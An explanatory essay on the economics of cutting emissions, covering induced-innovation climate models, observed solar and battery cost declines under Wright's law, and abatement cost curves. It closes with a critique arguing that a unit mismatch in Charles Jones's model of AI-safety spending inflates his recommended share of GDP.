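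The backstop has a larger effect under a stricter policy that holds emissions at their 1995 level. At the lowest initial price, it turns a loss of $8.2 trillion into a small gain.

The effect is much larger in a model that combines research with learning by doing. In *Induced technological change under carbon taxes*, innovation can make the cumulative emissions cuts from a carbon tax between 2000 and 2100 five times as large. In his 2004 paper, Popp objects that a model by Reyer Gerlagh and Wietze Lise, which includes both channels, covers only the energy sector and so omits effects on the rest of the economy. In the National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), Nordhaus still called the size of the effect "a major open question".

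### Research that follows the larger market

In the models described so far, a planner or a carbon tax determines how much energy research people do. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, models which technology researchers choose to work on. Its economy produces output from a clean input and a dirty one, and a fixed number of scientists each choose which of the two to improve.

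Scientists' choice of which technology to improve depends on two opposing effects. An improvement earns more in a larger market, which favours the more advanced technology. But the input from the less advanced sector is scarcer and sells at a higher price, which favours the technology that is behind. Their relative strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, the percentage by which the ratio of clean to dirty inputs rises when the dirty input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the clean one. If ε is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger, so scientists keep improving fossil fuels, which start ahead, and the gap widens every year.

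A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, it has the larger market, and scientists keep working on it after the subsidy ends. Waiting makes the reversal more expensive, because clean technology then has more catching up to do.

Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on a second threshold. Cleaner production makes the economy richer, which raises demand for everything, including the dirty input. In the long run, when only clean technology improves, the output of the dirty input changes in proportion to

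(clean productivity)^(1 − ε × (1 − α))

where α is the share of machines in the cost of producing each input. With α at one third, the exponent is negative when ε is above 1.5, and dirty production then shrinks without further help. At an ε of 3, doubling clean productivity halves dirty production. At 1.2, doubling it raises dirty production by about 15%, so a temporary subsidy only delays an environmental disaster, and the government has to keep intervening permanently.

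Acemoglu and his co-authors used elasticities of 3 and 10 in their simulations. In a 2011 comment on an earlier version of the paper, Jean-Charles Hourcade, Antonin Pottier and Etienne Espagne objected that the paper's values for the elasticity and for nature's absorption of carbon were unrealistic, and that more realistic values led to very different results. The objection is serious because the case for a temporary subsidy depends on whether the elasticity is above the threshold. Using a single elasticity for the whole economy also obscures large differences, since solar power replaces coal in a power grid much more easily than anything replaces kerosene in a long-distance aircraft.

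### Advice for the first decade

| Model | What energy research displaces | Advice for the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Goulder and Mathai, research | Other uses of scarce researchers, through a rising price | Abate slightly less than without induced research, and spend on research |
| Goulder and Mathai, learning by doing | Nothing | Usually abate somewhat more |
| Schwoon and Tol | The same as in Goulder and Mathai | Abate more, mainly because of inertia |
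| Nordhaus's R&DICE | Other research, dollar for dollar | Expect little from induced research |
| Popp, ENTICE | Other research, for half of each dollar | Keep the same carbon tax, and do about 1% more energy research |
| Acemoglu and co-authors | Research on dirty technology | Subsidise clean research heavily at once, alongside a carbon tax |

Some of these recommendations are compatible. Goulder and Mathai's advice to postpone some abatement does not justify postponing research, because the later abatement is cheaper only if the research happens first. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about equipment.

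Goulder recommends both carbon pricing and research subsidies. A carbon price makes polluters pay for the damage they cause, and a subsidy compensates firms for knowledge that others can copy. He also recommends announcing policies early, so firms have time to prepare. In one of his illustrative results, announcing a $25 carbon tax ten years in advance lowers its economic cost by about a third compared with imposing it without notice.

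The conflict between Popp and Acemoglu and his co-authors is harder to resolve. Both assume that energy research draws scientists from other work, but they disagree about the value of that work. In Popp's ENTICE model, the displaced research would have raised productivity throughout the economy, so losing it is a large economic cost. In Acemoglu's 2012 model, the scientists would otherwise have been improving fossil fuel technology, and the subsidy is meant to redirect them. Popp's model therefore overstates the cost of a clean-energy subsidy that mostly attracts petroleum engineers, and the 2012 model understates the cost of one that mostly attracts software engineers and medical researchers.

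The models also differ on whether research gets harder as a technology advances. In the 2012 model, each success improves a technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is, so the leading technology keeps its lead. In ENTICE, every discovery makes the next one in the same field harder. Popp's evidence for this is that energy patenting began to fall in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1982. That evidence comes from one country and one energy crisis. But if fossil fuel research also gets harder with each discovery, scientists have a growing reason to move to clean technology on their own, and less early subsidy is needed.

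## Assumed and observed costs of clean technology

The climate models described so far assume that costs fall at very different rates. In DICE, the backstop gets 1% cheaper every year until 2050. Bauer and colleagues make abatement 1.5% cheaper a year, and models with learning by doing often assume that costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience. Solar panels and batteries have long enough cost records to test assumptions like these.

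### Forecasts for solar panels and batteries

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams of modellers had produced them for a single comparison project. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a total fall of 23% and the highest implied less than 46%, while the actual cost fell by about 80%.

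The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has published solar cost projections since 2001. These were also consistently too high, even in scenarios with the strictest climate policy and the fastest technical progress. According to Way and colleagues, the IEA and the modelling teams made the same kind of error for wind power and batteries, but did better with fossil fuels.

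Part of the gap between assumed and observed costs comes from a modelling problem. In a model where costs fall as output grows, a planner who can see the future builds huge numbers of solar panels at once to bring the price down. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast a technology could spread and set a minimum price for it, called a "floor cost". Solar costs have since fallen through many of these floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs and point out that such constraints always make clean technology look more expensive. DICE has no explicit floor, but its backstop price falls by only 0.1% a year after 2050, which has nearly the same effect.

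The modellers called these figures projections and did not intend them as forecasts. Projected costs also depend on how much solar power people build, and some of the error in costs arose because the models assumed much less than the world went on to build.

The latest official figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports them in 2025 dollars. For power plants, it uses the levelised cost, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it produces.

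| Technology | Average cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 | Equivalent change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% | −14% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% | −8% |
| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% | −6% |
| Four-hour grid batteries | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | −95% | −18% |
| Hydropower | $62 per megawatt-hour | +41% | +2% |
| Geothermal power | $89 per megawatt-hour | +53% | +3% |

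The costs of solar and wind power have started to level off. Solar systems were about 6% cheaper to install in 2025 than in 2024, but higher financing costs offset the saving and the levelised cost stayed the same. The price of solar panels had fallen by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that they had to sell at very thin margins. That part of the fall came more from competition than from better technology, and it may partly reverse.

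IRENA expects installed solar costs to fall by about 40% between 2026 and 2035, or roughly 5% a year, compared with 13% a year since 2010. Earlier forecasts of a slowdown were wrong, but this one at least starts from a year in which solar's levelised cost didn't fall. The fall in battery costs shows no sign of slowing yet, with a drop of almost 30% in 2025.

### Wright's law

Way and colleagues compare two rules for forecasting costs. Under a generalised Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

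cost = c₁ × z^(−ω)

Here z is the number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and ω (omega) sets the speed of learning. Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 batteries and the latest one costs $100. With a learning rate of 20%, ω is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. The 2,000th battery then costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th about $51. Each further 20% cut in cost takes twice as many additional batteries as the one before.

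Solar power costs have fallen faster than this. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and 2,392 gigawatts in 2025, almost six doublings. Installed costs fell by 88% over the same period, or roughly 30% per doubling.

To express uncertainty, Way and colleagues add random yearly shocks to Wright's law, sized according to how erratic the technology's costs have been. Earlier work had tested this method on 50 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at each date. Across about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

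Way and colleagues then ran similar tests for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which are machines that split water to make hydrogen. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% range. But these tests used the amount of each technology that people went on to build, which a forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to decarbonisation. It also identifies biases in the usual way of fitting S-curves, which describe a technology's slow start, rapid growth and levelling off. Still, a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010, using a simple version of Wright's law, was far more accurate than any from the IEA or the integrated assessment models.

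The success of Wright's law doesn't prove that building solar panels made them cheap. If output grows by a constant percentage each year, cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, so Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same steady fall in cost. Solar energy production grew by 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every two years, and the two laws were about equally accurate in the tests. The tests therefore leave open how much of the fall in price the early solar subsidies caused. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort produces more progress, but they acknowledge that cumulative output does not directly cause costs to fall. They also mention some evidence that progress continues at the same pace after a market is saturated, which would favour Moore's law.

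DICE assumes that the cost of its backstop technology falls over time as in Moore's law, but at an unusually slow 1% a year. A technology with a learning rate of 20% would get cheaper that slowly if its cumulative output doubled only once every 22 years.

A slow rate may still be right for some technologies. Way and colleagues stress that most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar panels and batteries are among the few technologies that have progressed rapidly, so their learning rates can't simply be applied to a backstop technology that nobody has identified.

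### The cost of the last tons

How far cheap solar power helps with the last tons, which DICE prices at $515 in 2050, depends on the source of the emissions.

Electricity is the most favourable case. Dardour and colleagues report that, at good sites, solar panels with enough batteries to supply steady power at 95% reliability cost $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. New gas power in the United States costs about $53 per megawatt-hour and emits roughly 0.37 tons of carbon dioxide. Replacing it with steady solar power would cost between almost nothing and $80 per ton avoided. New gas power costs nearly $100 per megawatt-hour in countries where gas is expensive, such as Japan and Germany, but fewer sites there are sunny enough to match the best solar costs.

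The remaining 5% is much more expensive. Ignoring interest, a battery that costs $140 per kilowatt-hour and lasts 15 years adds about $26 to each megawatt-hour it delivers if it empties every day. If it empties only ten times a year, during long cloudy spells, it adds about $930, or roughly $2,500 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Grid operators would instead look for something cheaper, such as stored hydrogen, or burn gas and pay to remove the carbon dioxide. The cost of that alternative would determine the price of the last ton.

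Cheap solar power greatly lowers the cost of replacing jet fuel with fuel made from electricity. Burning enough jet fuel to emit a ton of carbon dioxide releases about 3.8 megawatt-hours of heat. Making that much fuel from electricity takes at least as much energy, and about twice as much if half is lost. With that loss, the electricity would have cost around $3,000 per ton avoided at the 2010 cost of solar power, about $400 per megawatt-hour. At $44 per megawatt-hour, it costs about $330. These figures exclude the cost of electrolysers and of the ton of captured carbon dioxide used as raw material, as well as the savings on ordinary fuel.

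Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead of coal to turn iron ore into iron, but their costs then also depend on the prices of electricity and electrolysers. Electrolyser costs are harder to predict than solar panel costs because the cost record is short and volatile. Way and colleagues' forecasts for electrolysers were the least accurate of those for the four technologies.

Cheap electricity does the least to cut emissions from cement, because more than half of a cement works' emissions come from the limestone, which releases carbon dioxide when heated, whatever the source of the heat. The works would have to capture that gas. But according to Way and colleagues, companies have used carbon capture commercially for 50 years, to extract more oil, and its cost has not fallen.

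Capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air could in principle offset any of these emissions, but Bauer and colleagues cite a cost range of $50 to $1,000 a ton, which is too wide to support or contradict the $515 figure.

Evolved Energy, an American consultancy, describes a similar division between cheap and difficult cuts in the United States. Electric vehicles, more efficient buildings and clean electricity could avoid more than two billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2050, at costs from below zero to just under $60 a ton. Cuts beyond that would need further coordination.

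The division also helps to reconcile DICE, in which abatement always costs money, with Way and colleagues' finding that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save money. They compare a "Fast Transition", which replaces fossil fuels by around 2050, with a "No Transition" scenario in which clean energy grows very slowly. The Fast Transition has about an 80% chance of being cheaper, even before counting any harm from climate change. The expected saving is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%.

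The saving is for the whole energy system, while the backstop price applies only to the last ton, so a transition can save money overall even if the last tons are very expensive to remove. Way and colleagues' model covers about 90% of energy use and leaves out emissions from farming and land use. They also note that using gas instead of synthetic fuels for some purposes might be even cheaper, although emissions wouldn't reach zero, so even in their model the last tons may still cost money to remove.

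The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of climate policy. If solar power is already the cheapest option, people will build a lot of it anyway, and the saving from those panels isn't a return on policy. Way and colleagues say that market forces favour most of the Fast Transition, but that it would still need policies to discourage fossil fuels.

The $515 price could be too high or too low. It comes from detailed energy models, and Way and colleagues found that such models, including some behind the latest IPCC report, still overstate solar costs. This bias would make the price too high wherever cutting the last tons of emissions depends on electricity. But it isn't evidence that the models overstate the cost of carbon capture, which has not fallen.

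### Curves built measure by measure

Instead of assuming a smooth cost curve, modellers can add up the costs of actual measures, as in the table for the invented island. The consulting firm McKinsey produced the best-known curves of this kind. Material Economics' *Greenhouse gas abatement cost curves* credits Per-Anders Enkvist with inventing the approach while he was at McKinsey, where he led work on a global curve and more than 30 national ones between 2007 and 2015. McKinsey published the second version of the global curve in *Pathways to a Low-Carbon Economy* (2009).

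To draw such a curve, analysts go through three steps:

1. They estimate how many tons each measure could avoid in a future year, such as 2030, compared with a baseline.
2. They take the measure's extra yearly cost, subtract the money it saves, and divide by the tons avoided.
3. They draw each measure as a block, with the tons as its width and the cost per ton as its height, and line up the blocks from cheapest to most expensive.

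The curve looks like a staircase and shows how much abatement could happen if everyone adopted each measure, which may be far more than will happen. *Scenario analysis McKinsey Pathways to a low carbon economy* (2015), a summary by Britain's Energy Research Partnership, says the results show economic potential and "not likely outcomes". The curves also tend to leave out the most expensive measures. McKinsey's curve for the United States excludes by design every measure above $50 a ton, so it contains no information about the backstop.

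Many of the first blocks on an abatement cost curve have negative costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insulating a house costs $80 a year over the life of the insulation, saves $120 a year in gas, and avoids half a ton of carbon dioxide a year. The cost is ($80 − $120) / 0.5, or −$80 per ton, so the owner would save money even if climate change didn't matter.

The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) recommends starting with the lowest abatement costs, which achieves the largest cut for a given budget. This ranking works for measures with a net cost, but it can put measures that save money in the wrong order. Suppose the same insulation goes into a coal-heated house, where it also saves $120 a year but avoids a whole ton of carbon dioxide. Its cost is −$40 per ton, so it ranks behind insulating the gas-heated house, even though it costs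 and saves the same amount and avoids twice as much carbon dioxide.

Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, argue that such curves should be only one of several tools for climate policy. They object that the curves omit benefits other than lower emissions, such as cleaner air when a coal plant closes, which makes some measures look too expensive. The curves also, they say, treat uncertainty only in a limited way and leave out how decisions at different times affect each other. Because each curve describes a single year, it can't show that a slow and expensive measure should start early, as Vogt-Schilb and colleagues later showed.

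Measures also affect one another, which a cost curve drawn as a row of separate blocks can't easily represent. Once a house has good insulation, a heat pump saves less gas and avoids fewer tons of emissions, so its cost per ton rises.

### Whether negative costs are real

Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) compared measure-by-measure cost curves from McKinsey and the IPCC with the cost functions of DICE and two similar economic models, FUND and PAGE. The IPCC's curve covers 43 activities and draws on 175 sources. In both curves, measures that save money could cut global emissions in 2030 by 16%. At costs up to $50 a ton, the IPCC's measures add up to a 43% cut, while the cuts in the three economic models average 26%.

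Removing the money-saving measures almost eliminates the gap between the engineers' and economists' estimates of emissions cuts, which then differ by less than two percentage points on average at costs from $20 to $50. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can cut emissions for free. The economic models assume that they can't, because people would already have taken any measure that saved them money.

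Engineering estimates leave out nonmonetary barriers, such as the trouble of finding a builder, a buyer's preference for a familiar car, or a lack of charging stations. Studies of individual efficiency programmes often find that they cost much more than engineers expected, but reviews of broader environmental policies often find that they cost less than economists expected. Kotchen and colleagues suggest that cost estimates from individual measures often need to go up and those from economic models need to come down.

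*CRED* (Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno, 2010) also uses McKinsey's data directly in a climate-economy model. It divides the world into nine regions and uses two McKinsey curves for each, one for farming and forestry and the other for the rest of the economy. Some of the curves had several hundred data points, so the team fitted a simple two-parameter equation to the part above zero.

The negative costs were awkward to model because a planner who maximises welfare would take all the money-saving measures immediately, even without a climate problem. In *Use of McKinsey abatement cost curves for climate economics modeling*, Ackerman and Bueno (2011) therefore gave these measures a cost just above zero. Their cost estimates were broadly comparable to those of EPPA, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but lower than those of some other integrated assessment models. They conclude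 that cutting emissions may be cheaper than such models have often projected.

Their adjustment settles less than it seems to because it removes the profit from the money-saving measures but still counts their tons of abatement, so the first part of the curve is still almost free. According to Kotchen and colleagues, these tons account for nearly all of the difference from economic models.

In DICE, abatement spending only reduces emissions, while in CRED, clean investment also adds to the economy's capital, at half the productivity of ordinary investment. Ackerman and colleagues chose the one-half figure provisionally because they had no systematic evidence.

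### One price for easy and hard emissions

DICE's formula can match the IPCC's estimates in two ways, which imply very different costs for cutting the last ton. With DICE's 2030 backstop price of about $629, its curve gives much smaller cuts than the IPCC estimates. One way to match them is to lower the backstop price until a carbon price of $50 produces a 43% cut. The other is to keep the backstop price and let the marginal cost rise with the cube of the control rate instead of its 1.6 power.

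| Curve for 2030 | Cut at $20 a ton | Cut at $50 | Cut at $100 | Cost of the last ton | Average cost per ton at zero emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's measures | 32% | 43% | At least 50% | Not covered | Not covered |
| DICE | 12% | 21% | 32% | $629 | $242 |
| DICE with a cheaper backstop | 24% | 43% | 66% | $193 | $74 |
| DICE with a steeper curve | 32% | 43% | 54% | $629 | $157 |

The steeper curve fits the IPCC's figures better and leaves the cost of the last ton unchanged. Lowering the backstop price because solar power has become cheap would imply that the last ton costs only $193, although nothing about cement has changed. The choice also affects policy. At DICE's optimal carbon price of $115 in 2050, the control rate is 39% with the original curve, 61% with the steeper curve and 82% with the cheaper backstop, if the backstop price falls at DICE's usual rate in each case.

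This comparison takes the IPCC's figures at face value. If hidden costs cancel out the apparent savings from 16% of the cuts, DICE's original curve is more accurate, as Kotchen and colleagues' comparison shows.

Wright's law is another problem for DICE's assumption that the backstop price will fall. If technologies get cheaper only as people build them, carbon capture at cement works will not get cheaper until someone pays for the first plants. A carbon price of $115 per ton would give companies plenty of reason to build more solar farms, but few would voluntarily buy a technology that costs $515 per ton avoided. Unless governments also paid for early plants or research, the carbon price would keep lowering the cost of avoiding the cheap tons and do little to lower the cost of the expensive ones.

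## Jones's model of spending on AI safety

Way and colleagues could check modellers' assumptions against the long cost record of solar panels, but AI safety has no such record, so Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had to assume how much risk a given amount of money would remove. In his March 2025 paper, Jones uses a single formula for this and concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety is worthwhile in most scenarios, even for people who put no value on future generations. That conclusion appears to rest on a mismatch of units. Correcting the mismatch reduces the best level of spending to zero at his baseline values, although not if the risk is several times higher.

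### From money to risk

The formula gives the probability of human extinction, δ (delta), for each level of spending per person, x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, and φ (phi) is the mitigable share of it. The first term is the floor, and the second is the mitigable risk, which shrinks by a constant proportion with each extra dollar. N is the number of people, so N × x is total spending, and α (alpha) sets how effective that spending is. Jones sets N to 1, which treats the whole country as one person.

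People spend on safety only during the T years before this one-time risk occurs. If they survive it, they consume all their income from then on.

Because α is hard to picture, Jones derives it from ξ (xi), the fraction of the mitigable risk that spending one year's entire GDP on safety would remove. His baseline for ξ is a half. In his August 2025 slides, a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. By the same formula, a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and a third to about 0.56%.

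| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations | Jones's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ0) | 1% | 0–2% | Conservative compared with surveys of AI researchers, whose median is 5% or 10% |
| Mitigable share (φ) | 50% | 0–100% | Covers every possible value |
| Share of mitigable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% | Covers nearly every possible value |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | US agencies use about $10 million, and AI might lengthen lives |
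| Years until the risk occurs (T) | 10 | 5–20 | Recent pace of progress in AI |

Jones also discounts the future by about 1% a year and assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption.

Giving every value of ξ equal weight is a fairly strong assumption, even though the ranges for φ and ξ look neutral because they exclude almost nothing. It implies that spending a year's GDP is about as likely to remove more than 90% of the mitigable risk as less than 10%, and nobody has tried spending that much on AI safety.

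### The best level of spending

With N set to 1, the best split between consumption and safety follows in four steps:

1. Spending one more dollar on safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction that a dollar of consumption would have given.
2. The dollar lowers the probability of extinction by α × φδ0 × e^(−αx).
3. Each unit of probability is worth βV, the discounted value of the rest of the person's life.
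4. At the best split, the cost equals the gain, which gives e^(αx) = α × φδ0 × βV / u′(c).

The left side rises with spending because each dollar removes less risk than the last. The right side falls because giving up consumption hurts more as consumption shrinks. The two sides are therefore equal at only one level of spending.

Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million, and discounting reduces it further to roughly 120 years of consumption. Multiplying this by a mitigable risk of 0.5% gives 0.6, so people would pay up to 60% of a year's income to remove that risk.

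At the baseline values, Jones finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. When he changes one assumption at a time, for example by halving the initial risk or the value of a life, optimal spending stays above 5% of GDP in every case.

Jones then solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He repeated this while valuing a future population as large as today's and letting the initial risk go as high as 10%.

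| Simulations | Mean spending (share of GDP) | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some value on future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

### When the best spending is zero

A third of the baseline runs end with no spending at all. To see why, it is enough to look at the first dollar, because every later dollar removes less risk. With no spending, e^(αx) equals 1. If income is also 1, so is u′(c), and the first dollar is worth spending only if

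α × φδ0 × βV > 1

Jones simplifies this by replacing α with ξ × T, so the test is whether effectiveness times willingness to pay exceeds 1. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the mitigable share were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if ξ were five times smaller, or if the initial risk were only 0.1%.

### Checking the units

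The calculations in this part are not Jones's, but they start from his baseline recommendation of spending 15.8% of income for ten years. Over the decade, each person would give up 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. By Jones's rule of thumb, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, so removing the entire mitigable half of the risk would be worth $50,000. The recommended plan costs more than that and removes only two-thirds of the mitigable half, a benefit of about $33,000. Discounting would reduce the benefit further.

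The problem seems to come from the footnote in which Jones derives α. He treats one year's GDP as 1/T of the income of a T-year period, which makes α about 6.9 at the baseline. Since the baseline period is ten years, an income of 1 then means ten years' income. But he enters the value of life as 180, which is its value in years of consumption, when in ten-year periods it would be 18. The condition therefore includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

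The calculation can use years or ten-year periods, as long as it uses the same unit throughout. In years, α is 0.69 and the remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption, so the test value is 0.69 × 0.005 × 122, or about 0.42. In ten-year periods, 6.9 × 0.005 × 12.2 gives the same result. Jones's rounded version gives 0.3 instead of 3. Both 0.42 and 0.3 are below 1, so the best level of spending is zero.

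Entering his numbers with the units mixed reproduces all 12 of his published scenario results to one decimal place, so the mismatch is very probably in the calculation and not just in the wording. The next table compares those results with the test value in a single unit.

| Scenario | Jones's best spending | Test value in one unit | Best spending in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.42 | 0 |
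| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 20% of the risk is mitigable | 5.9% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 80% of the risk is mitigable | 20.8% | 0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.14 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.63 | 0 |
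| Risk occurs after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.52 | 0 |
| Risk occurs after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Some value on future people | 29.5% | 1.55 | 4.9% |

Only the last scenario still justifies any spending. (Jones describes it as tripling the value of life, but his 29.5% corresponds to a factor of about 3.7. A factor of three would give 2.7% in a single unit.)

The simulations change just as much. With Jones's baseline ranges and a single unit, optimal spending is zero in roughly 85% of cases instead of a third. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, it is zero in about half. So the claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios doesn't hold for the ranges Jones chose.

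With a ten-year period, though, the mismatch has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten. The 15.8% of GDP a year that Jones reports for a 1% risk is the correct figure for a 10% risk. For a 5% risk, the correct figure is 8.3%, and spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones presents his 1% as a cautious choice that still justifies heavy spending. With consistent units, heavy spending is justified only if the risk is closer to the researchers' median estimates.

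Those estimates are weak evidence for a figure as specific as 5%. Jones quotes them without a time limit, but his model needs the risk for a single decade. In his discussion of the paper, Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the survey, including overconfidence and question framing. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who objected that many of the questions take an existential-risk perspective.

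The answer at a 1% risk would also become positive again if a life were worth about $24 million, or if spending a year's GDP removed more than 81% of the mitigable risk. Assuming that the whole risk is mitigable would not be enough on its own, because it raises the test value only to 0.85.

### Later versions of the claim

Jones's January 2025 draft already has the same footnote and the same 15.8%. The August slides still have the same calibration, test value of 3 and simulation results. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the version published as a book chapter, repeats the claim about 1% of GDP in its abstract.

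Gilson (2026) brings the claim to a wider audience in an article for Stanford's business school, translating 1% of GDP into more than $310 billion a year and quoting Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones's statement could be true even with the corrected model, if the risk is high enough.

In his August 2025 slides, Jones also gives a smaller figure of $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, which he calls straightforward to justify. He repeats the figure in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a talk to Stanford alumni, and calls it easy to justify. On his baseline assumptions, ten years of this spending would cost about 3% of one year's GDP and remove about 2% of the mitigable risk. That lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.011 percentage points, which is worth roughly $1,100 per person at $10 million a life. The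 cost is higher, at $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each of 340 million Americans. At a 5% risk, the benefit would be about $5,500 per person, nearly twice the cost.

### The formula as a cost curve

To turn Jones's formula into a cost curve, let m be the fraction of the mitigable risk that people remove, from 0 to 1. Since m = 1 − e^(−αx), the cost of reaching m is

x = −ln(1 − m) / α

and the marginal cost is 1 / (α × (1 − m)). The next table uses Jones's baseline values and counts costs in years of GDP, so that α is 0.69. The last column gives the cost of removing another 1% of the original mitigable risk, at the rate that applies at that point on the curve.

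| Mitigable risk removed | Remaining chance of extinction | Total cost in years of GDP | Cost per year over ten years | Cost of the next 1%, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 0.875% | 0.42 | 4.2% of GDP | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 1 | 10% of GDP | 2.9% |
| 75% | 0.625% | 2 | 20% of GDP | 5.8% |
| 90% | 0.55% | 3.3 | 33% of GDP | 14% |
| 99% | 0.505% | 6.6 | 66% of GDP | 144% |

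Each halving of the remaining mitigable risk costs another year's GDP. The cost is convex, as in DICE, where the first ton of abatement is almost free and the last costs the backstop price. In Jones's model, the first unit of risk reduction already has a substantial cost, and the marginal cost rises without limit as the mitigable risk approaches zero.

The curve also makes the zero-spending test easier to understand. Removing 1% of the mitigable risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth 0.61% of a year's consumption at every point on the curve. The cheapest 1% costs 1.4% of a year's GDP, and income equals consumption in this model, so even the first unit costs more than twice what it is worth.

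People in Jones's model would give up 61% of a year's income to eliminate the mitigable risk, but at his baseline price for reducing that risk, the optimal spending is zero. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare a large willingness to pay with actual safety spending, which they put at close to zero, and call the underinvestment "colossal". They may be right, but their comparison leaves out the price of reducing the risk.

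### Why exponential?

Jones assumes the exponential formula to "make additional progress" and offers no evidence for its shape. The formula is convenient because it has a floor, diminishing returns and only three parameters. Jones ends his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of mitigation spending.

The curve's shape matters most for small budgets, which are far from Jones's one data point. He assumes what a whole year's GDP would do, and the exponential form then determines what the first billion dollars would do. Another curve could pass through the same point and start out much steeper. In an invented example, the share of mitigable risk removed is 1 − 0.5^(√X), where X is total spending in years of GDP. A year's GDP still removes half of the mitigable risk, but the first dollars remove far more than on Jones's curve. With everything else at Jones's baseline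 and all costs in the same unit, the best spending rises from zero to about 0.34% of GDP a year, which happens to be almost exactly his $100 billion. Spending at that rate would remove about 12% of the mitigable risk.

A curve that starts out flat would make small budgets look even worse than they do in Jones's formula.

Jones also makes a rougher estimate that doesn't rely on the exponential. He rewrites the condition for the best spending in terms of the elasticity of risk, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%:

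spending / consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life

Jones finds it plausible that the elasticity is at least 0.01. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, spending is then at least 1.8% of consumption. The July slides use an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which also gives 1.8%, and the August slides return to the original values. The elasticity is clearly a guess, since it changed tenfold between two presentations of the same model.

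Lashkari writes the condition in dollars, which gives 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person, and he puts question marks over the 0.01. If that $1,000 covers a ten-year period, it is $100 a year, or less than 0.2% of consumption. Unlike the exponential formula, a constant elasticity never leads to zero spending, because it implies that the first dollars remove risk extremely cheaply. The choice of formula therefore affects whether small amounts of safety spending are worth anything, separately from the size of the risk.

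### What a life is worth, and who pays

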